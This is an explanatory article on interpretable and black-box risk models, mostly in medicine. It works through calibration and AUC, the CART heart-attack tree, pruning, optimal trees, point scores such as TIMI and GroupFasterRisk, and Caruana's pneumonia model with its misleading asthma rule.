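# Interpretable and black-box models: what makes a prediction understandable and worth trusting

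## What a risk prediction is, and what makes a model a black box

Hospitals, banks and courts use predictive models, nearly always computer programs, that take some facts about a person and estimate the chance that something will happen to them. Some fit on an index card, and anyone can check them with a pencil. Others are called black boxes, either because they involve more arithmetic than a person could follow or because the companies that own them keep them secret. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should rely on a black box for a serious decision, and what would justify it. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals record what they knew about each patient and who later died.

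Suppose a doctor in an emergency department reads that a patient has a 23% risk of dying within a year, and asks why. The doctor may want to know which facts about the patient went into the calculation and why they produced 23% rather than 5%. Or the doctor may want to know what in the patient's body is putting her in danger, and whether treating it would help. The doctor may also doubt the number and want to know why anyone should believe it.

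A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for the others. *Advancing screening tool for hospice needs and end-of-life decision-making process* describes a one-year mortality score for emergency patients at Taipei City Hospital. The score uses five features, or model inputs: age, two short clinical scores, cancer, and an existing do-not-resuscitate order. The order roughly doubles the odds of death in the calculation, so it belongs in an account of how the model reached its number, but it explains almost nothing about the patient's illness. It mostly records what she and her doctors already expected, and removing it would not cure her. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the same distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where she points out that an "explanation" in machine learning concerns how a model works and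 not how the world works.

### Training a model and testing it

Developers start with records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Each record pairs a patient's features, such as being 71 and having cancer, with an outcome, such as dying within the year. A training algorithm searches for the settings that make the model's predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. The settings are the weights in a formula, one for each feature, or the questions and cut-offs in a decision tree. After training, the developers fix the settings and apply the model to patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

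Training only reduces error and does not look for causes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that a model can reduce error through correlation alone. In a toy example from the later published version, every orange object in a collection of pictures is a basketball, so a model may learn to label all orange things as basketballs. It will score very well until it is tested on other orange objects, such as pumpkins.

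Many medical models add up evidence on a scale of log odds. The odds of an event are its chance divided by the chance of its absence, so a 23% risk of death means odds of 0.23 / 0.77, or about 0.30. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that figure, about −1.2. Statisticians like this scale because a model can add or subtract any amount on it without producing a risk below 0% or above 100%. In the Taipei score, cancer adds 1.46 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.31. The effect on the risk depends on the patient's starting risk. Adding 1.46 raises a 5% risk to about 18% and a 23% risk to about 56%.

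A flexible enough model can also fit coincidences in its training records, such as three patients who shared a birthday and died. Statisticians call this overfitting. An overfitted model usually overestimates risk for new patients at high risk and underestimates it for those at low risk. To check for this, developers test the model on patients they kept out of training.

The source of those patients matters a great deal. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish internal validation, which uses patients from the same population as the training records, from external validation, which uses patients from another place, time or setting. The basketball model would pass an internal test, because the only orange things in the pictures held back for testing would also be basketballs.

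### Ranking patients, and getting the risk right

Testers can check two different things about a model's predictions. The first is how well the model ranks patients by risk. This is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The second is calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk of death will die.

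A model can have a high AUC but poor calibration. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 300 patients, 50 of whom die.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 23% | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 70% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

To calculate the AUC, we pair each of the 50 patients who died with each of the 250 who survived, which makes 12,500 pairs. In 8,384 pairs, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. In another 3,332, the two patients had the same predicted risk, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUC is therefore (8,384 + 1,666) / 12,500, or 0.80, which is respectable for a medical model. But the predicted risks add up to 99 deaths when only 50 occurred, and a patient with a predicted risk of 23% has a real risk nearer 8%. If the hospital replaced the three predictions with 2%, 8% and 40%, the order of the patients and the AUC would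 stay the same. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing all the risks from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUC would not change, but no woman would then seem to need major surgery.

Choosing between real models by AUC alone can favour the one with worse calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which an earlier study had tested on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

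Good calibration on average is not enough either, because errors in different groups can cancel out. *Frailty assessment and risk prediction by GRACE score in older patients* reports a small study of older heart-attack patients in which an established risk score predicted that 18.5% would die within a year, and 16.7% did. Among the frail patients, it predicted that 27.8% would die, but 47.5% did. Among the rest, it predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. The study was too small for a formal test of calibration, but gaps of that size would matter to a doctor treating a frail patient.

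Even a sound prediction that a patient's risk is 23% depends on the model, the records it was built from, and the group of past patients in which it places her. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Their AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, but two were clearly miscalibrated, and the same person could get very different risks from different models.

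Those groups change. In the Taipei score's middle band, 23.7% of the patients who came in between 2015 and 2017 died within a year. In a later group, which also included patients from a second branch of the hospital, 29.9% of those in the same band did. Calibration worsens in this way when a hospital takes in sicker people, or when treatments and referral habits change.

Ranking can also get worse. Epic Systems, which makes the record software used in a large share of American hospitals, sells an End-of-Life Care Index that predicts death within a year. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) computed an AUC of 0.89 from Epic's own figures at three sites, but a pooled AUC of 0.76 from three independent studies. Some of that drop comes from the choice of patients, since two of the three studies looked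 only at people with cancer. In one of them, *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025), every patient had metastatic cancer, and when everyone is gravely ill there are few easy pairs to rank. But the third study covered more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over and still found an AUC of only 0.82. Less is known about calibration because most of the studies in the review did not report it, a common omission according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of mortality models in heart surgery.

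### Two kinds of black box

A hospital that buys the Epic index can test it but can't inspect how it works, because Epic keeps the model secret. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for any human to comprehend. The two often go together, but either can occur alone.

Rudin presents a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. If a company kept this simple rule secret and sold only its predictions, the model would be a black box to the defendant, even though anyone could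 easily apply the rule by hand. COMPAS may also be a black box only because it is secret. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it.

A neural network is a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic. Suppose one has billions of weights, all of them published. Anyone can download it, run it on any input and look up every number inside it, but they could not tell from those numbers how it gets from a patient's record to a prediction of 23%.

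Publishing the secret rule would make it readable, but the network would remain a black box even if it were published. People who study a published network at least know which features go in and can experiment with it, whereas the owner of a secret model may not let outsiders query it at all. Rudin adds that outsiders can easily reconstruct a simple secret model from its answers, so a company whose income depends on the secret has a reason to make the model complicated.

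### How much of a model a person can read

Lipton distinguished three ways in which a person might be said to understand a model. The most demanding is simulatability, which means that someone can take the patient's features and the model's settings and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A decision tree with three questions easily meets this standard, as does the small published tree for heart-attack patients whose arithmetic is shown later. The second is decomposability, which means that each part makes sense by itself, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. A formula with 200 weights might qualify if each weight attaches to something a doctor recognises. The weakest is algorithmic transparency, which means that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single best answer, but may understand little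 about the resulting model.

A model's family alone does not determine its grade. Lipton noted that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still use his grades to sort methods. They place decision trees under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and "nearest neighbours", which predicts from the most similar past cases, under algorithmic transparency. This is a fair guide to what each method is good for, provided the decision tree is small.

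People can also misinterpret a model whose parts they can read. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Both weights are easy to read, but a reader who took each one as the effect of the vaccine would be wrong at least once.

It seems that a person can work through a model whose parts don't make sense to them. In *Improving Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "character" was too low. Anyone could apply a rule like that step by step without knowing what the bank had measured. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead treats the grades as nested, so that any model a person can work through also has parts that make sense.

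An interpretable model is one whose own form lets a person follow how its inputs produce its output. It must meet at least one of Lipton's two stronger grades, and its features must mean something to the reader. Knowing how the developers trained it is not enough.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. It might list the features that seemed to matter most for this patient, or point to similar past patients. A doctor who asks how an interpretable model arrived at its number can look at the calculation itself, but a post hoc explanation gives her a description of the calculation. She then has to ask about its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Lipton cites a system in which one model made choices and a second produced written reasons for them. The second model was trained to imitate the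 reasons human players gave, so its text could be plausible and still not describe how the choices came about. Lipton also thought that people are interpretable only in this after-the-fact way, since they may decide by one process and explain by another.

### Trust and warranted trust

Reading or explaining a model is supposed to let people trust it, and Lipton asked what this adds. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, people can trust a sufficiently accurate model, and interpretability serves no purpose. He answered that people ask to see inside a model when the test score leaves out something they care about. They may fear that future patients will differ from those in the test, or want to know which patients the model gets wrong as well as how many.

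A doctor may also trust a model for a bad reason, such as a professional-looking screen. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, separate trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the model's capacity to do a stated job. The job has to be stated because a model may deserve trust for one job and not for another. The model in the invented hospital is fine for deciding whom to see first but dangerous for telling a family the odds. Trust is warranted when people rely on a model only as far as its real reliability justifies. To detect warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people rely on the model, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If their reliance doesn't change, it wasn't based on the model's quality. By this standard, a doctor's trust is unwarranted if it comes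 from the look of the screen, even when the model is good.

They describe two routes to warranted trust, and compare them to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her opinion or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. The first kind of trust requires the user to understand the model's real reasoning and to find that it agrees with what she already knows about good reasoning on the subject, so a layman can't get it from a medical decision tree, however short. The second kind requires a test that resembles the conditions of use, and the Epic index shows how much that resemblance can matter.

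The main positions on black boxes differ in what they rely on. Rudin argues that people should use only models they can read for serious decisions. Defenders of post hoc explanation would keep the black box where it predicts best and add a separate account of each output. Others hold that a model that has passed rigorous tests on new patients needs no explanation. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether readable models predict less well, whether post hoc explanations are faithful enough to act on, how well results on past patients predict a model's performance on the next one, and whether seeing an explanation improves doctors' decisions. It is also unclear whether a readable formula, a post hoc explanation or a good test result would tell the doctor what was putting her patient in danger.

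## Decision trees and point scores: models that can be checked by hand

### A tree for heart-attack patients

In the late 1970s, researchers at the medical centre of the University of California, San Diego recorded which of 215 heart attack patients were still alive after 30 days. They also recorded 19 features of each patient during the first 24 hours in hospital. Age and blood pressure were numbers and the other 17 were yes-or-no findings, according to the original account reproduced in *Lecture 4* (Corrada Bravo and Irizarry, 2010). The statisticians Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone used these records to build a decision tree that identifies patients likely to die within 30 days. They published it in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, whose initials, CART, became the name of their method.

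A doctor needs at most three questions to use the tree:

1. Was the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) 91 or less during the first 24 hours? If so, the patient is at high risk.
2. If not, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the risk is low.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat? If so, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.

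The tree classifies a man of 58 whose blood pressure fell to 84 as high risk after one question, so his age and heartbeat make no difference. A woman of 71 whose blood pressure never fell below 118 gets past the first question but is over 62.5, so her result depends on her heartbeat. She is at low risk if it is normal and at high risk if she has sinus tachycardia.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, redraw the tree from the book, with low blood pressure leading straight to high risk. TIBCO's *Characteristics of Classification Trees*, a page of software documentation, gets the tree wrong. It says a patient is at high risk "then and only then" if pressure is above 91, age is above 62.5 and sinus tachycardia is present. By that rule the man of 58 would be at low risk, and so would a patient with a systolic pressure of 60, who may well be in shock.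 A doctor could catch this mistake without seeing any data, which is an advantage of so short a model. Nobody reading through the millions of weights in a neural network would notice that one had been miscopied.

The tree leaves out a lot of information, including the difference between a patient of 63 and one of 93. The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer count this as a strength because it lets the doctor start treatment sooner. They add that the tree classified heart-attack patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* makes the stronger claim that it beat every other known test, but 215 patients from one hospital are limited evidence for that.

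### How a program grows a tree

A program picked the three questions by trying every possible one. A cut-off only matters if it falls between two patients, so with 215 patients, age and blood pressure allow at most 214 cut-offs each. The age cut-off of 62.5, for example, separates patients aged 62 from those aged 63. The other 17 features allow one question each, so the program compares at most 445 questions at the start.

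CART looks for the question that best separates the patients who died from those who survived. It usually measures this with Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared proportions of each outcome in a group. This equals the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group, with replacement, had different outcomes. The impurity is 0 if all the patients had the same outcome. With two possible outcomes, its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when half the patients died.

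Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, 40 of whom died. The proportions who died and survived are 0.2 and 0.8, so the impurity is 1 − (0.04 + 0.64), or 0.32. A question about low blood pressure splits the patients into a group of 20 with 14 deaths and a group of 180 with 26 deaths. The impurity of the small group is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.42, and that of the large group is about 0.247. Weighting each by its share of the patients gives 0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.247, or about 0.264, so the question lowers the impurity by about 0.056. Impurity falls even though the small group is more mixed than the original 200 patients, because the large group is less mixed and holds nine tenths of them.

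The program makes the same calculation for every other question, keeps the question with the largest drop, and then repeats the process within each of the two groups. Programmers call this procedure greedy because it takes the best step available at each point and never reconsiders it.

Choosing the question that leaves the fewest errors, though it may seem simpler, can produce ties between very different questions. If half of 800 patients died, one question might divide them into a group with 300 deaths and 100 survivors and another with 100 deaths and 300 survivors. A second question might produce a group of 200 patients who all died and a group with 200 deaths and 400 survivors. If the program predicts the more common outcome in each group, it makes 200 errors with either question. But after the second question, only 600 patients need more questions, because the other 200 all died. Gini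 impurity reflects this difference, falling by 0.167 with the second question and by 0.125 with the first.

### Missed deaths and false alarms

Once the program stops splitting a group, the group becomes a leaf of the tree and needs a label. Labeling every leaf with its more common outcome treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The American Mathematical Society reports that in the heart-attack study, Breiman and his co-authors treated calling an at-risk patient a survivor as worse than the opposite mistake, by a ratio of 8 to 3. They arrived at the ratio empirically.

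The ratio changes what "high risk" means. If a proportion p of the patients in a leaf die, labelling them all low risk gives an average penalty of 8p per patient, and labelling them all high risk gives 3(1 − p). High risk has the smaller penalty when p is above 3/11, or about 27%, so a patient in a high-risk leaf may still be much more likely to live than to die. A doctor who sees only the three questions can't tell this, because the tree doesn't show the penalties used to choose its labels.

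In the invented hospital, suppose the program's next question is about age and divides the 180 patients into a group of 60 with 18 deaths and a group of 120 with 8 deaths. If both kinds of error count equally, the question doesn't change any prediction, because most patients in each group survive. But if the errors are weighted 8 to 3, the group of 60, with its death rate of 30%, is classified as high risk, and the total weighted error for all 200 patients falls from 226 to 208.

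### Pruning

The program could go on until every leaf contains only deaths or only survivors. It would then make no errors on its training records, but it would overfit them. Stopping as soon as a question brings little improvement is also a bad idea, since a weak question sometimes opens the way to a strong one. CART therefore grows the full tree and prunes it afterwards, minimising

R(T) + α × (number of leaves)

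where R(T) is the average cost of the errors that tree T makes on the training records, and α is a charge for each leaf. The table gives this sum for four trees from the invented hospital, on the assumption that the full tree has 45 leaves.

| Tree | Leaves | R(T) | Sum at α = 0.01 | Sum at α = 0.05 | Sum at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 1 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.33 |
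| Blood pressure, then age | 3 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Fully grown | 45 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

When the penalty per leaf, α, is very low, the full tree is best. At 0.05 the best of the four trees has three leaves. At 0.10 the age question is no longer worth including, because it adds a leaf but reduces error by only 0.09. As α rises, the program removes whichever branch reduces error least per leaf it adds, producing a series of progressively smaller trees that ends with a single leaf.

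The program chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the patients at random into about ten parts, builds trees on nine of them, and records the trees' errors on the tenth, weighted by seriousness. It repeats this until each part has served once as the test, and picks the α with the lowest total weighted error. Then it builds the final tree from all the records. In the heart-attack study, each part would have held 21 or 22 patients. Cross-validation lets a small study use every patient for both building and testing, but it is still a form of internal validation.

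Olshen illustrated this limit in *A Conversation with Richard A. Olshen* (Rice, 2015). He imagined a program trained at a medical centre on the breast scans of 500 women with cancer and 500 without, then used at a county fair, where perhaps one woman in 500 has cancer. The program may not work very well there. He found it amazing that people still had to point out such mistakes in 2013.

### When a tree stops being readable

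A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight leaves, while a tree with ten levels can have 1,024. A doctor could still follow one patient through ten questions, but could hardly check the whole tree for mistakes the way they could check the heart-attack tree.

A small change in the data can change even a short tree. Suppose that in the invented hospital a question about fast heartbeat would put 25 patients with 16 deaths on one side and 175 with 24 deaths on the other. This would lower the impurity by 0.0553. The blood pressure question would lower it by 0.0556, so the program would put that question first. Then a nurse corrects one chart to show that a patient who died had a fast heartbeat. The heartbeat question now lowers the impurity by 0.062 and becomes the first question in the tree. The later questions may change too, because the program is now dividing different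 groups.

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, acknowledged that trees are unstable in this way. The instability matters more to people who want to learn from a tree than to people who only want its predictions, because two very different trees can predict about equally well. *Discovering Effect Modification in an Observational Study of Surgical Mortality* (2016) recommends treating a CART tree as an interesting way to divide the data and no longer searching for the true tree. The same paper suggests that clinicians took to CART because many of their decisions are discrete, such as whether to send a patient to intensive care. Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, was more sceptical that trees resemble clinical decisions and argued that the groups they pick out are often hard to interpret or believe. The heart-attack tree is easier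 to interpret and believe than most, since low blood pressure, old age and a racing heart are all plausible warning signs, but that doesn't show that another 215 patients would have produced the same three questions.

Breiman's remedy was to average the predictions of many trees. His method, bagging, draws patients at random from the training records until it has a new set of the same size, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It grows a tree on that set, then repeats the process many times. All the trees vote on the prediction for a new patient. A random forest, which Breiman developed later, also limits each split to a random handful of the features. This makes the trees less alike, so their errors cancel out better.

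Averaging makes the predictions steadier but the model unreadable. If 115 of 500 trees predict that a patient will die, the forest's estimate of her risk of death is 23%. To find out why, a doctor would have to trace the patient's path through all 500 trees, most of them much deeper than the one for heart attacks, and would end up with 500 separate lists of reasons, which is why a random forest counts as a black box. Breiman seems to have thought steadier predictions were worth the loss of readability. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he criticised other statisticians for relying almost exclusively on models of how the data arose, even though algorithms that leave the mechanism unknown had made rapid progress in other fields.

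### Searching for the best small tree

Greedy growing can miss good trees, so people who want to keep a single short tree can look for a better one. Suppose that patients die if they take exactly one of two medicines and survive if they take both or neither, with 50 patients in each of the four groups. Splitting on either medicine produces two groups of 100, each with 50 deaths, so neither split lowers the impurity. A greedy program would start with some irrelevant feature that happened to do slightly better, even though a tree that splits on one medicine and then the other makes no errors.

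Rudin and others developed a program called GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) to find such trees. Like CART's pruning, it minimises the error on the training records plus a penalty for each leaf. CART compares only the trees it can get by cutting back one greedily grown tree, whereas GOSDT compares all the trees that could be built from a given set of yes-or-no questions.

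With 445 questions to choose from, there are about 88 million ways to put one question at the top of a tree and one on each branch below it, and each further level multiplies the number enormously. GOSDT keeps the best tree found so far and calculates the lowest score that each partly built tree could reach when finished. If that is no better than the best score so far, GOSDT discards the partial tree and everything that could grow from it, so it doesn't have to check every tree individually. It also stores its results for each group of patients, because different questions often lead to the same group. When it finishes, it has proved that no tree in the set has a lower score. With many questions or deep trees, it may take too long to finish.

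The choice of method also changes trees built from real medical data. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) compares an optimal tree for predicting heart attacks and strokes with trees from two greedy programs. Both greedy programs chose the same cut-off for one split because it was the best at that step, while the optimal tree used a different one. Among overweight people, one greedy program split on smoking before diabetes because smoking was more statistically significant at that point. The optimal tree split on diabetes first.

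"Optimal" describes a tree's score on its training records. An optimal tree can still fit coincidences in those records, and correcting a single record can still change which tree is optimal. But the search does rule out the possibility that a readable tree did badly only because the program chose a poor first question. Anyone who wants to know how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable tree has to rule that out first.

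### Adding up points

Trees are a clumsy way to represent risks that add up. If five findings each raise the log odds of death by a fixed amount regardless of the others, a tree needs a separate leaf for each of the 32 combinations. With 215 patients, each leaf would have about seven. A point score needs only five numbers, and a doctor can add them in any order.

The widely known TIMI risk score addresses nearly the same question as the San Diego tree. It estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack with a raised "ST segment" on the heart tracing. In Merck Manuals' *Mortality Risk at 30 Days in STEMI*, a systolic pressure below 100 adds 3 points, age from 65 to 74 adds 2, and age 75 or over adds 3. A heart rate above 100 adds 2 points, as do signs of heart failure. If neither patient had any other finding on the list, the man of 58 with a pressure of 84 would have 3 points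 and a risk of 4.4%, and the woman of 71 with a pressure of 118 and a heart rate of 110 would have 4 points and a risk of 7.3%. The tree puts both at high risk. If the woman also had signs of heart failure, she would have 6 points and a risk of 16.1%, but the tree would still not distinguish her from the man. The two tools use slightly different measurements and groups of patients, so these figures don't show which is more accurate.

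Intensive care has used point scores since the early 1980s. The best-known families are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score), whose second version is SAPS II. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) report in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* that analysts generally chose variables with significance tests and combined them with a statistical method such as logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum on the scale of log odds. The analysts also drew on medical expertise. They had to decide how strict the tests should be, where to cut each variable into ranges, and how to turn fractional weights into points that a doctor could add. APACHE grew to 142 variables by Zhu and colleagues' count, which makes missing values and mistakes more likely.

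Experts alone set the points in some scores. In 1996 a committee set the ranges of SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, by consensus, giving each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, took a close variant of SOFA and used a program to choose new cut-offs and whole-number points from the records of 14,848 patients. The AUC for death in intensive care rose from 0.751 to 0.811, which suggests that the experts' points left much of the information in the measurements unused. But the study left out 90% of the available patients because each was missing at least one measurement, and some measures of calibration error got worse. Nobody has yet tested the new version on patients from elsewhere.

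OASIS, the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score, was developed with more automation than the older scores. Its developers selected variables with a "genetic" algorithm, which keeps and recombines the more successful sets of variables over many rounds. They set the points for each range with another search method, which repeatedly moves a swarm of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. Zhu and colleagues object that both methods are slow and may not find the best available scores.

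### How GroupFasterRisk chooses the points

Zhu and colleagues built their own program, GroupFasterRisk, to make all these choices at once. It begins by turning each variable into a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient's highest heart rate was above 119. It then looks for the points w, a constant w₀ and a multiplier m that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + w₀)/m))

Here xᵢ is the list of yes-or-no features for patient i, and w·xᵢ is the patient's point total. The outcome yᵢ is +1 if the patient died and −1 if the patient survived. Each term of the sum is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what happened. If the predicted risk is 23%, the penalty is 1.47 if the patient dies and 0.26 if the patient survives.

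Without further conditions this would be ordinary logistic regression, with fractional weights on everything. GroupFasterRisk adds the conditions that make the result usable at the bedside:

- The points and the constant are whole numbers, and at most λ of the points differ from zero.
- Each number of points wⱼ lies between limits aⱼ and bⱼ that the user can set.
- At most γ variables have any points at all. All the ranges of heart rate count as one variable.
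- The multiplier m is greater than zero.
- If the user wishes, the risk may only rise, or only fall, as a given variable increases.

The multiplier reduces rounding error. Suppose the best weights for two findings are 0.97 and 0.22 on the log-odds scale. Rounded to whole numbers, they become 1 and 0, so the second finding no longer affects the score. With a multiplier of 9.3, the program can assign them 9 points and 2 points, then divide the patient's total by 9.3, which nearly restores the original weights.

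Finding the best whole-number solution is so hard in general that GroupFasterRisk, unlike GOSDT, produces good approximations instead. It first solves the problem with fractional weights, adding features step by step while keeping several promising candidates. It then uses the best candidate to generate a varied pool of others that predict about as well and meet the conditions. Finally, it tries different multipliers on the best members of the pool and rounds their weights one at a time, taking into account the effect on the total penalty. The user can then choose from several scorecards. Zhu and colleagues consider this one of the main benefits, because doctors often know what is wrong with a card only when they see it, and most programs would then make them start again.

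### One patient on the 15-variable card

Zhu and colleagues trained GroupFasterRisk on records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and published a 15-variable card that estimates the risk of dying in hospital. The card uses measurements from the patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. Suppose the 71-year-old woman becomes much sicker and goes to intensive care, where she needs a ventilator.

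| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 71 | 7 |
| Not admitted for planned surgery | 12 |
| On a ventilator | 9 |
| Lowest systolic pressure 65 | 5 |
| Lowest breathing rate 15 a minute | 5 |
| Highest blood urea nitrogen (a sign of kidney trouble) 40 | 5 |
| Urine output 1,000 ml | 5 |
| Highest oxygen pressure in arterial blood 200 | 4 |
| Lowest score on the Glasgow Coma Scale (3 to 15, with 15 fully alert) 10 | 2 |
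| Highest temperature 38.2 °C | 2 |
| **Total** | **56** |

She gets no points for the other five variables. Her highest heart rate was 98, her lowest blood sugar 95, her highest bilirubin 1.0 and her lowest blood pH 7.30, and she has no metastatic cancer. On the card, 56 points correspond to a risk of 23.5%.

The formula gives the same answer. On the card, 67 points corresponds to a 50% risk, so w₀ is −67, and the other listed risks imply a multiplier of about 9.3. Her log odds are therefore (56 − 67) / 9.3, or about −1.18, which converts to a risk of 23.5%. Each point multiplies the odds by about 1.11, so an increase of between six and seven points doubles them. Without the 9 points for the ventilator, her predicted risk would be about 10%, but this does not estimate the effect of switching the ventilator off.

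Doctors can also question each line of the card. Passing more than 7,085 ml of urine in a day adds 15 points, more than being over 80 does. So few patients do this that the score may be based on a handful of records. A heart rate that never rises above 83 adds 3 points, while one that peaks between 83 and 105 adds none. That could reflect something real about very sick patients or a coincidence in the training data. Zhu and colleagues had forced the risk to move in a single direction for bilirubin, urea nitrogen, blood pressure and the coma scale, but not for heart rate. If doctors at a particular hospital thought the heart rate line made no sense, they could add heart rate to that list and rerun the program, or look through the pool for another card that predicts about as well without that line.

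## The case for using models that people can read

Rudin and Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, think people making serious decisions need models they can check and correct line by line. Rudin wants policymakers to refuse black boxes unless somebody has first seriously tried to build a readable model. She says she has worked on many problems in medicine, criminal justice and finance and has yet to find one that needed a black box. Caruana bases his case largely on a 1990s project about pneumonia.

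### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Low-risk patients are safer at home because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but on another their lead was only about 0.02.

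The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It predicted less well than the networks, but people could read what it had learned, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, and it arose because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the researchers needed to predict a patient's risk before anyone had decided on treatment. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

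The networks had almost certainly also learned from the same records that asthma was protective. The researchers knew several ways to fix that, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have seen a rule showing this. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

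### Adding up curves

In the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets with a type of model that hadn't existed in the 1990s. The records covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The model was an additive model with terms for pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline shared by everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two features together, and a reader can view it as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Point scores belong to the same family, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out, because they also add up a separate contribution from each finding.

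*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes how a program fits the curves. "Explainable boosting machine" is now the usual name for this kind of model. The program starts by giving every patient the same risk, the overall death rate. It then grows a very small decision tree on one feature, say age, to predict the remaining errors. It adds only a small fraction of that tree's correction to the model, 1% in this paper, and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature it starts again, for up to 5,000 rounds. Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters. At the end, the program adds up all the trees that used age to get the age curve.

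Next, the program ranks the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 features by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove. The pneumonia model kept ten, which brought it to 56 terms. One of the ten pairs combined age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer can't represent this, because cancer would have to add the same amount at every age.

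Finally, the program shifts each curve up or down so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value then means higher than average risk for that term, and a negative value means lower. This shift also lets someone delete a curve without moving the predictions as a whole up or down.

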